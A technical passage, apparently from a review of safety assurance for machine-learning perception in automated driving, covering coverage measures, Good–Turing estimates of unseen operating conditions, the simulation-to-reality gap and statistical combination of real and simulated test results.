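Kim and colleagues also made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44. Images with small disturbances that did not change the original model's answers exposed 46, although NLC's developers had assumed that such a set must be weaker. A difference of two is too small to show that the disturbed images are better, but it is enough to refute the assumed ranking. Kim and colleagues conclude that coverage and fault detection are different properties. A set of only difficult cases may expose many faults but have low coverage.

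In the most recent experiment, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether six coverage measures respond to errors or merely to novelty in language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had small changes, such as a misspelling, that left the model's answer the same, and the other had similar changes that made the answer wrong. If a measure responds to errors, the second group should add clearly more coverage than the first.

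Boundary coverage of Llama-2 rose from 45% to between 62% and 68% when Ren and colleagues added texts that caused errors. But harmless changes also raised it by about 22 percentage points on average in models of that type, so nearly all the increase came from the texts being new.

The best argument for these measures is that they can detect a lack of variety. In the same study, coverage was higher for test sets with more varied inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and for sets with a better spread across categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests slightly raised the number of error-causing inputs, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract or 3.35% according to its introduction. If a batch of new recordings adds almost no coverage, it probably resembles the existing data, and engineers can look elsewhere before they pay for labels. Kim and colleagues also mention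 a related measure, combinatorial coverage of image features extracted by a second network, which correlates strongly with fault detection.

Internal coverage is therefore useful for choosing tests but provides little support for a claim about the failure rate. It is particularly poor at revealing missed objects. If a network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing because its neurons respond as they do to an empty road, that image adds no coverage, and a tester who selects images by coverage would discard an image that reveals a failure. Most of the experiments have also used errors that researchers created by making small, deliberate changes. Kim and colleagues note that there is not yet a comprehensive collection of real faults on which to compare the measures properly.

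### Estimating the unseen mass

The 940 combinations missing from the 20-scene test might make up half of all driving or almost none of it. To assess the risk, engineers need to know the total probability of these combinations in operation, called the unseen mass. They can estimate it from the conditions that occurred only once in the sample.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of condition $i$, and suppose a sample contains $n$ independent scenes from operation. The condition is absent from the sample with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected unseen mass is

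$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The probability that condition $i$ occurs exactly once is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all conditions gives the expected value of $f_1$, the number of conditions seen once. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}=\mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}]$$

The ratio $f_1/n$, called the Good–Turing estimator, therefore has the same average as the unseen mass of a sample with one scene fewer. If we remove each scene from the sample in turn, its condition is missing from the remaining scenes only when it is a singleton, meaning that it was seen once, and $f_1/n$ is the fraction of scenes for which this happens.

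If 10,000 scenes contain 120 singletons (conditions that appear only once), the estimated unseen mass is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, so about one new scene in 83 would show a condition that the sample lacks. Engineers can calculate this estimate without knowing how many conditions exist or how common each one is.

### How far the estimate can be off

The estimate is slightly too high on average. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the excess is less than $1/n$ for $n$ scenes, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 scenes. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes an estimator with a smaller bias, but at this sample size random error matters much more than bias. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can reach about $0.62/n$ in the worst case, or a typical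 error of 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 scenes.

A safety claim needs an upper bound that holds for a finite sample. Two things can go wrong: the actual unseen mass may lie above its expected value, and the singleton count may lie below its own. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a result for the first: the probability that the unseen mass exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$. For the second, replacing one scene changes $f_1$ by at most 2, and a standard inequality then gives a probability of at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. If each may go wrong with probability $\delta/2$, then with a confidence of at least $1-\delta$

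$$M_n\;\le\;\frac{f_1}{n}+\left(1+\sqrt2\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 scenes, 120 singletons and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.6%, so the unseen mass could be as high as 5.8%. Reducing that term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 21 million scenes.

This bound is very cautious because it holds for every possible distribution of conditions. The 2014 paper on the urn scheme gives another bound that also uses the number of different conditions seen. If the 10,000 scenes contain 600 different conditions, this second bound puts the upper limit at about 2.7%. The calculation assumes that the number of scenes is random, as it would be if a fleet recorded for a fixed time.

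Engineers can also split the sample and use the exact binomial bound. They list the conditions in the first 5,000 scenes and count how many of the other 5,000 show a condition not on the list. If 100 do, the conditions missing from the list have a total probability of at most 2.4% at 95% confidence. If none do, the bound is 0.06%. Adding the conditions from the second half to the list can only reduce the total probability of those still missing.

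All these calculations require independent scenes, and consecutive video frames are not independent. A rare condition that lasts ten frames appears ten times, so it is no longer a singleton, and the estimate of what remains unseen comes out too low. A recording could contain hundreds of conditions that each occurred on only one drive and still give an estimate of zero. As with failure rates, the remedy is to count drives instead of frames. The estimate also applies only to more data from the same source, so it can't show what a car will meet in a different city. Simulated scenes that engineers add to fill gaps must stay out of the count because they are not a sample of real driving.

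Even with independent scenes, the estimate can have a large relative error. The 2014 paper describes distributions for which, at some arbitrarily large sample sizes, $f_1$ has a fixed positive probability of being zero while some mass remains unseen. No estimator avoids large relative errors for every distribution, so an estimate of zero still needs an upper bound on the unseen mass.

### From unseen conditions to undiscovered failures

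*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the Good–Turing estimator to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. The paper treats the program's execution paths as species and the inputs as animals caught by an ecologist. In one example, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on a widely used image library in 12 hours. By then, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 8 in 10 million.

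The same example shows that many conditions can remain unseen even when their combined probability is small. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach, but only about 7 in every million inputs would reach the remaining 22%. The number of unseen paths is also harder to estimate than their probability. The estimated total fell from about 6,400 paths after 12 hours to 5,408 after a week.

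Böhme argues that the unseen mass also limits the risk of an undiscovered error. Böhme splits the inputs on each path into two groups, those that cause an error and those that do not. If no error has occurred during testing, all the error-causing groups are still unseen, so their total probability cannot exceed the unseen mass of this finer division. The finer division then also has the same singletons as the original paths. The ratio $f_1/n$ therefore estimates an upper limit on the error probability, even if some errors lie on paths that the tests have already taken.

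The argument needs a margin for chance. If a program has only one path and 1,000 tests have taken it without an error, there are no singletons and the estimated unseen mass is zero, but under the zero-failure rule the error probability could still be as high as 0.3%. When there are many singletons, the zero-failure rule gives the tighter bound. If the 124.8 million inputs from the first 24 hours were independent, the rule would limit the error probability to about 2.4 in 100 million, about one-thirtieth of the estimated unseen mass.

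Böhme notes that the result covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the test equipment can recognise, and that it requires the probabilities of the different paths to stay roughly constant. Real fuzzers violate this last condition because they concentrate on inputs similar to those that have already led to new paths. In experiments with six programs, the estimates still became more accurate as testing went on. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certification companies could set limits on this residual risk, and that certificates should state the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

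A perception component rarely meets the first requirement, that no error has occurred. A condition is also not safe merely because it appeared in the test, since a detector can find one pedestrian on a wet road at night and miss the next. The failure rate in the conditions already seen has to enter the calculation separately:

$$p\;\le\;\sum_{\text{seen}} w_i\,p_i+M_n$$

As before, $w_i$ is the share of use in condition $i$ and $p_i$ is the failure rate there. The bound has the same form as the one for known but untested conditions, but it now uses the unseen mass as the share of use in conditions that nobody had listed. If the failure rate in the seen conditions is at most 0.3% and the unseen mass is at most 2.4%, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. Of that, 2.4 percentage points come from assuming that the component always fails in unseen conditions.

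Adding the unseen mass is unnecessary when the test inputs are a random sample of use. Such a sample contains rare conditions as often as they occur, so the measured failure rate and its confidence bound already allow for them, and the addition would count the same risk twice. It is useful when engineers have chosen the test scenes by hand or reweighted them. They can then compare the list of tested conditions with a random sample of recordings from the road. Each recording must be labelled with its weather and street condition, but doesn't need boxes drawn around the pedestrians.

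### How finely to describe the conditions

Every figure for coverage or unseen mass depends on what counts as one condition. Nothing is unseen if "driving" is the only condition, but if the description includes every pixel, each image is a condition seen only once and the estimated unseen mass is 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, provide a recent example. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data:

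$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ in use, $N_n(x)$ is the number of times $x$ occurs in $n$ samples, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. When $\tau=1$, the expression gives the unseen mass. Pal and colleagues report a value of about 95% at $\tau=5$ for both movement data from wrist sensors and hospital admissions, and conclude that such blindness is a general property of machine-learning systems in use.

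In a third data set, also from body-worn sensors, the blind-spot mass rose each time the states were defined in more detail, although the 1,533 samples stayed the same. Defining states by activity alone, such as walking or climbing stairs, gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78.

These samples are also far from independent. Each covers five seconds and starts two and a half seconds after the one before, so neighbouring samples share half their data. A brief movement can therefore appear in two or more samples and no longer count as a singleton. The samples come from two people and total about an hour of recording, which is too little to estimate how other people move.

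Pal and colleagues present their method as a Good–Turing framework, but they do not use the Good–Turing estimator for their reported results. They replace $P(x)$ with the state's share of the sample, $N_n(x)/n$. This gives any state that never occurred a probability of zero, so the estimated unseen mass is zero for any data set. The 95% describes only states that occurred. For the hospital data, it means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis code that occurred at most four times in the sample.

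The Good–Turing method extends to such thresholds. It estimates the total probability of states seen exactly $r$ times as $(r+1)f_{r+1}/n$, where $f_{r+1}$ is the number of states seen $r+1$ times. Adding these estimates for $r=0$ to $\tau-1$ gives the share of samples whose state occurred at most $\tau$ times:

$$\widehat{B}_n(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}k\,f_k$$

The published calculation stops at $\tau-1$, so it omits the term $\tau f_\tau/n$, which is the whole estimate when $\tau=1$. At $\tau=5$, including that term can only raise the 95% figure, so the main problem with that figure is the choice of states.

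With 78 states, at most 77 could have fewer than five samples, so the published measure could not exceed about 20% for the 1,533 samples. Reaching 95% required a description of the wrist data with roughly 400 states or more. Pal and colleagues created this finer description to compare the wrist data with the hospital data, where each diagnosis code was a state. Both descriptions were so fine that most states had only a few samples, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence of a general law.

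A model can also have a high blind-spot mass and a low failure rate. It may handle a movement it has seen only twice well because that movement resembles a common one. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy on states with enough examples and its accuracy on the others. This split is correct for any model, but it sets no ceiling on overall accuracy unless the accuracy on the sparse states is known. The method is more useful for planning, because it shows which states contribute most to the blind-spot mass and so where more data would help.

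Continuous descriptions still require a choice about what counts as a new scene. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimator to data without categories by counting the sample points that lie further than a distance $r$ from all others. To apply this to images, engineers would have to choose $r$ and a way to measure the distance between two scenes. As $r$ increases, the share of scenes that count as new falls from nearly all to almost none.

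The description of the operating domain should be detailed enough that the component fails at about the same rate throughout each condition. Engineers can check this by subdividing a condition that has many test cases and comparing the failure rates of its parts. If the failure rate on wet roads at night is very different with and without street lighting, the description should include lighting. Engineers should settle the description before they count, or report the unseen mass at several levels of detail. Otherwise, anyone can lower the figure by merging conditions.

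If the description leaves out an attribute, describing the other attributes in more detail will not reveal a gap in it, such as the lack of girls among SMIRK's pedestrians.

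## When does a result on synthetic data hold for the real world?

Synthetic data come from a simulator, a renderer or a generative model instead of a recording of the world. Engineers can use them to fill gaps in a test set, such as wet roads at night, and to test situations that are too rare to record or too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out between parked cars. A simulator can show the same street twice with only the fog changed, so any difference in a detector's output must come from the fog. It also supplies exact labels, even for hidden objects. Engineers can repeat the whole test after each software change with little extra work.

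These advantages help a safety argument only if the component behaves on real images much as it does on synthetic ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving, known as the reality gap. A simulation that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road do not appear in the test. A simulation can also produce failures that would not happen on the road, and these false alarms waste engineers' time.

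### How much realism each use requires

Synthetic data needs less realism for training than for any other use. If engineers evaluate the trained model on real data, unrealistic training images can make the model worse without making it look safer than it is.

A search for failures can also be useful when the simulation is quite unrealistic, because engineers can try to reproduce each simulated failure with a real recording or on a test track, and discard the false alarms. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the component is safe, because the simulation may lack whatever makes it fail. The search also doesn't give a failure rate, because it is a debugging test.

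When engineers use simulation to check one rare condition, such as a truck in fog at night, a pass becomes part of the safety argument, so the main danger is false confidence. The simulation must reproduce whatever makes the condition hard for the component being tested, which matters much more than background details such as the brickwork of houses. For a camera, it must include how fog reduces contrast, and for a LiDAR, how droplets scatter the laser light.

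An estimate of the failure rate requires simulated scenes in the same proportions as in use, and simulated results that match real ones at least on average. Let $q$ be the simulated failure rate, $u$ the share of simulated passes that would fail in reality, and $v$ the share of simulated failures that would also fail in reality. The actual failure rate is then

$$p=(1-q)\,u+q\,v$$

Suppose 200 of 100,000 simulated scenes fail, so the simulated failure rate $q$ is 0.2%. If half of those scenes would also fail on the road, along with 0.1% of the scenes that passed, there are about 200 real failures, and the real failure rate $p$ is also about 0.2%. The two rates match only because there happen to be about as many false alarms as missed failures, roughly 100 of each. If engineers fix everything that failed in simulation and the fixes affect nothing else, the simulated rate drops to zero, but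 the real rate is still about 0.1%.

### Rendering, replay and generation

A game engine builds a scene from three-dimensional models and calculates what a camera would see. CARLA, one such simulator, appears in 45 of the 235 studies in the survey, more than any other. Engineers control everything in the scene and know where everything is. The typical error is simplification, because the engine shows only the objects and surfaces that someone has modelled. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real recording with a similar simulated view and point out differences in the overall look of the image, the vehicle, the road markings and the other road users.

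Replay feeds a real recording to the system under test, so the images have real noise and clutter. It works well for a detector that judges one frame at a time. But the recording does not change in response to what the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the next frames show the street from the wrong place, and the driver behind does not react. Newer methods reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from the recording and render it from other positions. These renderings can match the recorded images well and still be wrong away from the recorded path.

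Generative models can produce images that look very much like photographs. Some translate a rendered picture into a realistic style. Others, called diffusion models, create an image step by step from noise, guided by a text or a map of the scene. Both kinds typically err by changing the content of the image. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Fidelity* that image translation can remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary, which makes the label wrong even though the picture is convincing. Generated images therefore lose the advantage of exact labels unless someone checks that the content still matches the label.

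### What it means for a synthetic image to be faithful

Researchers use "fidelity" for several properties. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) introduced four kinds that apply to individual images, and Safaei and colleagues added decisive-feature fidelity.

| Kind of fidelity | What has to be similar in the real and synthetic case | What it can overlook |
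|---|---|---|
| Input | The images themselves | Small differences that change the model's output |
| Latent-feature | Activity inside the network | A change in the few features that decide the output |
| Output | The model's outputs | The same output for a different reason |
| Safety-aware | The outputs that affect safety | The same safe result for a different reason |
| Decisive-feature | The parts of the image on which the output depends | Errors in the method that identifies these parts |

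Each definition works in the same way. For output fidelity, let $R$ be the set of real images that fit a description such as "pedestrian crossing in rain", $F$ the model and $D_{\text{out}}$ a measure of the distance between two outputs. A synthetic image $x_s$ is faithful within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\exists\,x_r\in R:\quad D_{\text{out}}\big(F(x_s),F(x_r)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one", so a single real image is enough. A rendered pedestrian in rain may match one photograph in which the detector succeeds, while the detector fails on many other photographs of pedestrians in rain. A claim about rain in general therefore needs many pairs of rendered and real images from randomly selected rainy scenes.

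Safety-aware fidelity is closest to what a safety argument requires, because it is meant to ensure that tests on synthetic data reveal the failures that would occur in reality. When Cheng and colleagues tuned an image generator to reduce the fidelity gaps, safety-critical errors on synthetic and real data became more strongly correlated.

Decisive-feature fidelity addresses a different worry, that a model can produce the same output on real and synthetic images for different reasons. For example, a model might steer left in both versions of a scene, because of a pedestrian in the real image and because of a road sign in the synthetic one. Engineers who then move the simulated pedestrian to see how the model responds will learn little about how it responds to real pedestrians.

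### Similar outputs from different evidence

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement in outputs implies agreement in evidence, using paired real and synthetic versions of the same cases. The real images came from KITTI. The synthetic ones came from Virtual KITTI 2, which rebuilds some of KITTI's drives in a game engine, with the camera following the same path frame by frame. The researchers selected 96 matched scenes from three drives.

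Ten diffusion models were trained to turn a colour-coded map of each virtual scene into an image like the Virtual KITTI version. One learned only to reproduce that image. The other nine also had to make one of three perception models respond as it did to the real image, by matching its outputs, its decisive evidence, or its evidence for each type of object in the scene. The perception models did not change during the experiment. One predicts a steering angle. The other two are parts of the same network and mark the drivable road surface and the lane lines.

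The researchers identified the decisive evidence by looking for the smallest change to an image that would shift the model's output. They first reduced the output to a single number $s(x)$, such as the steering value or the average probability that a pixel is road, and set a target 0.1 away from it. An optimisation procedure then adjusted the pixels to make this quantity small:

$$\big(s(x')-s_{\text{target}}\big)^2+w\,\text{mean}\,|x'-x|+\lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

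Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one. The first term pulls the output towards the target, the second penalises large changes, and the third (total variation) penalises speckled changes. The weights $w$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. The procedure ran for 60 or 80 steps. The researchers kept the version with the smallest change among those that achieved at least 80% of the intended shift.

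The amount by which each pixel changed forms the evidence map $M$. Safaei and colleagues averaged each map over a grid of 16 × 16 cells and calculated the distance between the real and synthetic maps:

$$D=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\big(M_i(x_r)-M_i(x_s)\big)^2$$

If similar outputs implied similar evidence, pairs with higher output agreement scores would have smaller distances, and the rank correlation between the two would be strongly negative. The last column of the table comes from 60 further pairs in two drives that were not in the generators' training data.

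| Perception model | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Rank correlation in two other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable surface | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

The correlations are weak, and for steering the sign is the opposite of what one would expect. Distance between the network's internal features predicted the evidence no better, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.20. Image similarity was usually a poor predictor too, although one measure of it reached a correlation of −0.41 for the drivable surface in the two other drives. The study measured image similarity against the Virtual KITTI version rather than the photograph, so it provides less evidence about whether photographic realism helps.

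It is less clear how often a model gives the right output for the wrong reason. Safaei and colleagues count 426 of 2,880 cases (14.8%) in which the synthetic image ranked high for apparent fidelity but the model's evidence differed strongly, compared with 13.5% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The rankings are also relative, so an image can rank high even when the outputs agree poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.45 for the drivable surface and only 0.12 for lane lines, and one lane-line pair presented as an example of high apparent fidelity scored 0.20. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of fidelity are separate properties than that matching outputs often rest on different evidence.

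### A planted cue and a failed improvement

Weak correlations would also appear if the evidence maps were mostly noise, so the researchers built a case in which they knew what the maps should show. They retrained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the brightness of the patch was the only guide to the correct steering angle, so the model learned to use the patch and ignore the road. For the other, the patch carried no information. The researchers then set the patch on 60 new images to encode the original model's prediction.

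Both copies now agreed equally well with the original model's output (a score of 0.66), but their evidence maps differed. The copy that relied on the patch had 3.5 times as much evidence on the patch as chance would produce, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that relied on the road. The first copy's map was also 2.1 times as far from the original model's map as the second copy's was.

This shows that the method can detect a wrong reason, at least for steering. Safaei and colleagues could not build a similar control for the other two models. The control also compares two models on the same image, whereas a simulation test compares one model on two images. In an early attempt, they instead planted a false cue in the synthetic images, but the distance did not change significantly. They attribute this to their simplified way of planting the cue and leave a better version to future work.

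None of the nine generators with an additional training goal produced significantly closer evidence than the plain one, and the three that targeted the steering model produced visibly broken images. The test used only 96 pairs, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result conflicts with *Quantifying Fidelity*, in which tuning reduced the distance for all three perception models on 425 held-out pairs. The earlier study adjusted a generator's settings without retraining its weights, and it selected and tested the pairs differently. Safaei and colleagues can't tell which difference explains the conflict.

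The most serious limit Safaei and colleagues report concerns the evidence maps. When they used a second, simpler method to find the evidence, the two methods ranked the synthetic images similarly for the drivable surface, with a correlation of 0.87. For steering and lane lines, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.11. They therefore recommend using the distance to pick out suspicious scenes, not to rank generators. The benchmark also covers only still images from one camera, all from the same collection of drives. In their view, a large distance is a reason to question a simulated result, but a small one is no evidence of safety. A safety argument would also need evidence on whether the scenes with a large distance are the ones where simulation and road tests give different results, which the experiment did not examine.

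To repair a simulator, engineers need to know what in the scene caused a difference. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) added up the evidence for each type of object in 2,126 pairs of KITTI and Virtual KITTI images. In the synthetic images, the steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. But in the images from the ten generators, terrain had less influence on average. A list of such differences may therefore apply only to one combination of perception model and image source.

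### Simulated runs against physical runs

A more direct check is to run the same test in simulation and in reality and compare the outcomes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) does this with a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. It tests two driving systems. One is a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, and the other has separate parts that detect obstacles by LiDAR, plan a path and follow it.

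Besides full simulation and physical runs, the experiments included two hybrids. In one, the physical car drove but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received the car's real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

| Driving system and track | Physical | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
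|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR system, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR system, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

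Of 29 runs in each setting, 7 physical runs (24%) and 5 simulated runs (17%) failed. These totals are fairly close, but no combination of driving system and track failed in both settings. On the hard track, the camera network failed only in simulation and the LiDAR system failed only in the physical runs, so engineers who relied on the simulation would have chosen the worse system.

The researchers traced the LiDAR failures to perception. When they gave the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles, all eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs on the hard track succeeded. The typical distance between the simulated and physical paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The simulated LiDAR had provided cleaner data than the real one, which detected some obstacles too late. On the hard track, the camera network did worse in simulation than in physical runs, because it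 had learned from real images and the simulated ones looked too different.

The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate. At the same throttle setting it travelled 30% too far, and its turning radius in left turns was 45% too small. Using the physical car removed nearly all of these errors, but the camera network still failed every run on the hard track when its images were simulated. Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as physical testing in every case. Part of this agreement is to be expected, since most of each image came from the real camera, and the method still requires the physical car and the room.

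These results come from only a few runs. If the LiDAR system's true failure rates on the hard track were equal in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. For the camera network, a split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1% of the time. The runs also repeated a few layouts, so they show that both kinds of error happen, but not how often. The researchers note that the car was small, the tracks simple and the graphics not fully realistic. They expect similar problems, of a different size, with full-scale cars and industrial simulators.

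Few studies compare the outcomes of simulated and physical tests. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 measured a safety outcome such as the collision rate. The researchers could not determine how many studies traced an error in the simulated images through to a changed test result. A better image may not change the car's behaviour, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and failure.

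### A safety case that stayed inside its simulator

The safety demonstration for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking system from 2022, has no reality gap because it claims safety only within the simulator. Borg and colleagues created the images in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and state that SMIRK "shall never be used in a real vehicle". An earlier paper on the project, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), describes a network trained only on synthetic data and a planned later version trained on both real and synthetic data.

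SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then uses the camera image to classify each object as a pedestrian or not. Another check, which the developers call a safety cage, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If the network identifies a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image, the car brakes with full force.

Borg and colleagues report as one of their main lessons that the simulator was weakest at supplying negative examples, which are images of things that are not pedestrians. Real roadsides contain far more kinds of these things, such as statues, posters and coats on fences, than the simulator's catalogue does. SMIRK must produce no more than one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres, but a test in the simulator can establish this only for objects in the catalogue. The gap would matter on a road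 because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract sudden braking for nothing.

The safety cage would also have to change. Because it was trained only on simulated images, it might classify every real camera image as unlike its training data, and so reject real pedestrians along with the statues. Moving SMIRK to a real car would therefore require new data and new tests, even if its operating domain stayed the same.

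### What synthetic evidence can support without real tests

Synthetic tests can fully support a claim about behaviour in the simulator, as they do for SMIRK. They can also expose faults that do not depend on how realistic the images are. If planning software receives the exact position of an obstacle and still steers into it, the software has a fault whether or not the obstacle looked real. Any simulated failure is also a good reason to run a physical test of the same situation.

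Simulated tests alone cannot show that a camera-based component rarely fails on real roads. If a simulation that matches the operational profile produces no failures, $q$ is zero and the formula for the actual failure rate reduces to $p=u$, the share of simulated passes that would fail in reality. More simulated runs give no information about that share. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million would take 3 million physical repeats of simulated scenes, as many tests as without a simulator. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 repeats.

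Running the scenes in a second simulator does not solve the problem, because two simulators can share the same errors. Engineers can do without real tests only by making assumptions about how simulated and real results are related. This is why statistical methods for pooling the two depend on paired data, and why official guidelines call for physical comparisons. When engineers retrain the component or update the simulator, $u$ can change, so they have to work out which matched tests to repeat.

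## How can real and synthetic test results be combined in one estimate?

Suppose a driving system fails 20 of 200 real tests and 600 of 10,000 simulated ones. The simplest way to combine these results is to count every test equally, which gives 620 failures in 10,200 tests, or 6.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6% to 6.5%. This pooled figure is an average of two different failure rates, with 98% of the weight on the simulated one. If the true failure rate on the road is close to the 10% seen in the real tests, the interval is wrong, and running more simulations will narrow it without moving it closer to 10%.

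### Correcting the real result with paired tests

Paired data allow better use of the simulations. Suppose engineers rebuild the 200 real scenes in the simulator, and the system fails 14 of them, or 7%. It also failed 12 of these 14 in reality. In the 10,000 other simulated scenes, it fails 6%. The higher simulated failure rate suggests that the 200 scenes were slightly harder than average, so the real failure rate of 10% is probably a little too high. Correcting for this uses only the difference between the two simulated rates, so it still works if the simulator is too easy overall.

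Statisticians call an auxiliary measurement used in this way a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the method to self-driving cars and robots. Their estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

Here $F_i$ is the real result of paired test $i$ (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), $G_i$ is the simulated result for the same scene, and the $G'_j$ are the results of $k$ further simulated scenes. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. For any fixed $\beta$, the two simulated terms cancel on average if all the scenes come from the same distribution, so the simulator's errors do not bias the estimate. They affect only its variance:

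$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}-\frac{2\beta\,\text{Cov}(F,G)}{n}+\beta^2\,\text{Var}(G)\left(\frac1n+\frac1k\right)$$

This is smallest when $\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(F,G)}{\text{Var}(G)}$. Substituting that value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)=\text{Var}(F)\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{n+k}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results for the same scene. The last form shows where the gain comes from. The share $\rho^2$ of the variation, which the simulator predicts, averages out over all $n+k$ scenes, but the remaining share averages out only over the $n$ real tests.

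In the example, $\rho$ is 0.69 and the best $\beta$ is 0.80. The correction lowers the estimated failure rate from 10% to 9.2% (10% minus 0.80 times one percentage point) and its standard error from 2.1 to 1.5 percentage points.

Dividing $n$ by the factor in brackets gives the number of real tests that would be equally precise without simulation. For 200 real tests:

| Correlation | With 1,000 simulated tests | With 10,000 | With unlimited simulation |
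|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 216 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 253 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 338 | 385 | 392 |
| 0.95 | 807 | 1,736 | 2,051 |

Running more simulations cannot reduce the variance of the combined estimate below $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from the real tests alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.7, going from 10,000 simulations to infinitely many reduces the variance only as much as seven more real tests would. Luo and colleagues also derive a formula for the cheapest mix of real and simulated tests. If a real test costs 1,000 times as much as a simulated one, the formula gives about 31 simulations per real test at a correlation of 0.7 and about 96 at 0.95.

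The simulator's value for a combined estimate depends on whether it ranks scenes correctly, not on whether its overall failure rate is right. In the model-car experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, physical and simulated runs had similar numbers of failures, but on different combinations of system and track, and the correlation works out at about −0.26. Simulations like these could reduce the variance of the combined estimate by at most 7%.

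### A check on the driving results

Luo and colleagues tested the method with a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. It replays two seconds of a recording and then lets the driving software steer for eight more. They had 138 real events at intersections, each with a simulated counterpart, and 781 further simulated events. For the average distance to the nearest other vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. They calculate that the same precision would have taken 807 real events without simulation.

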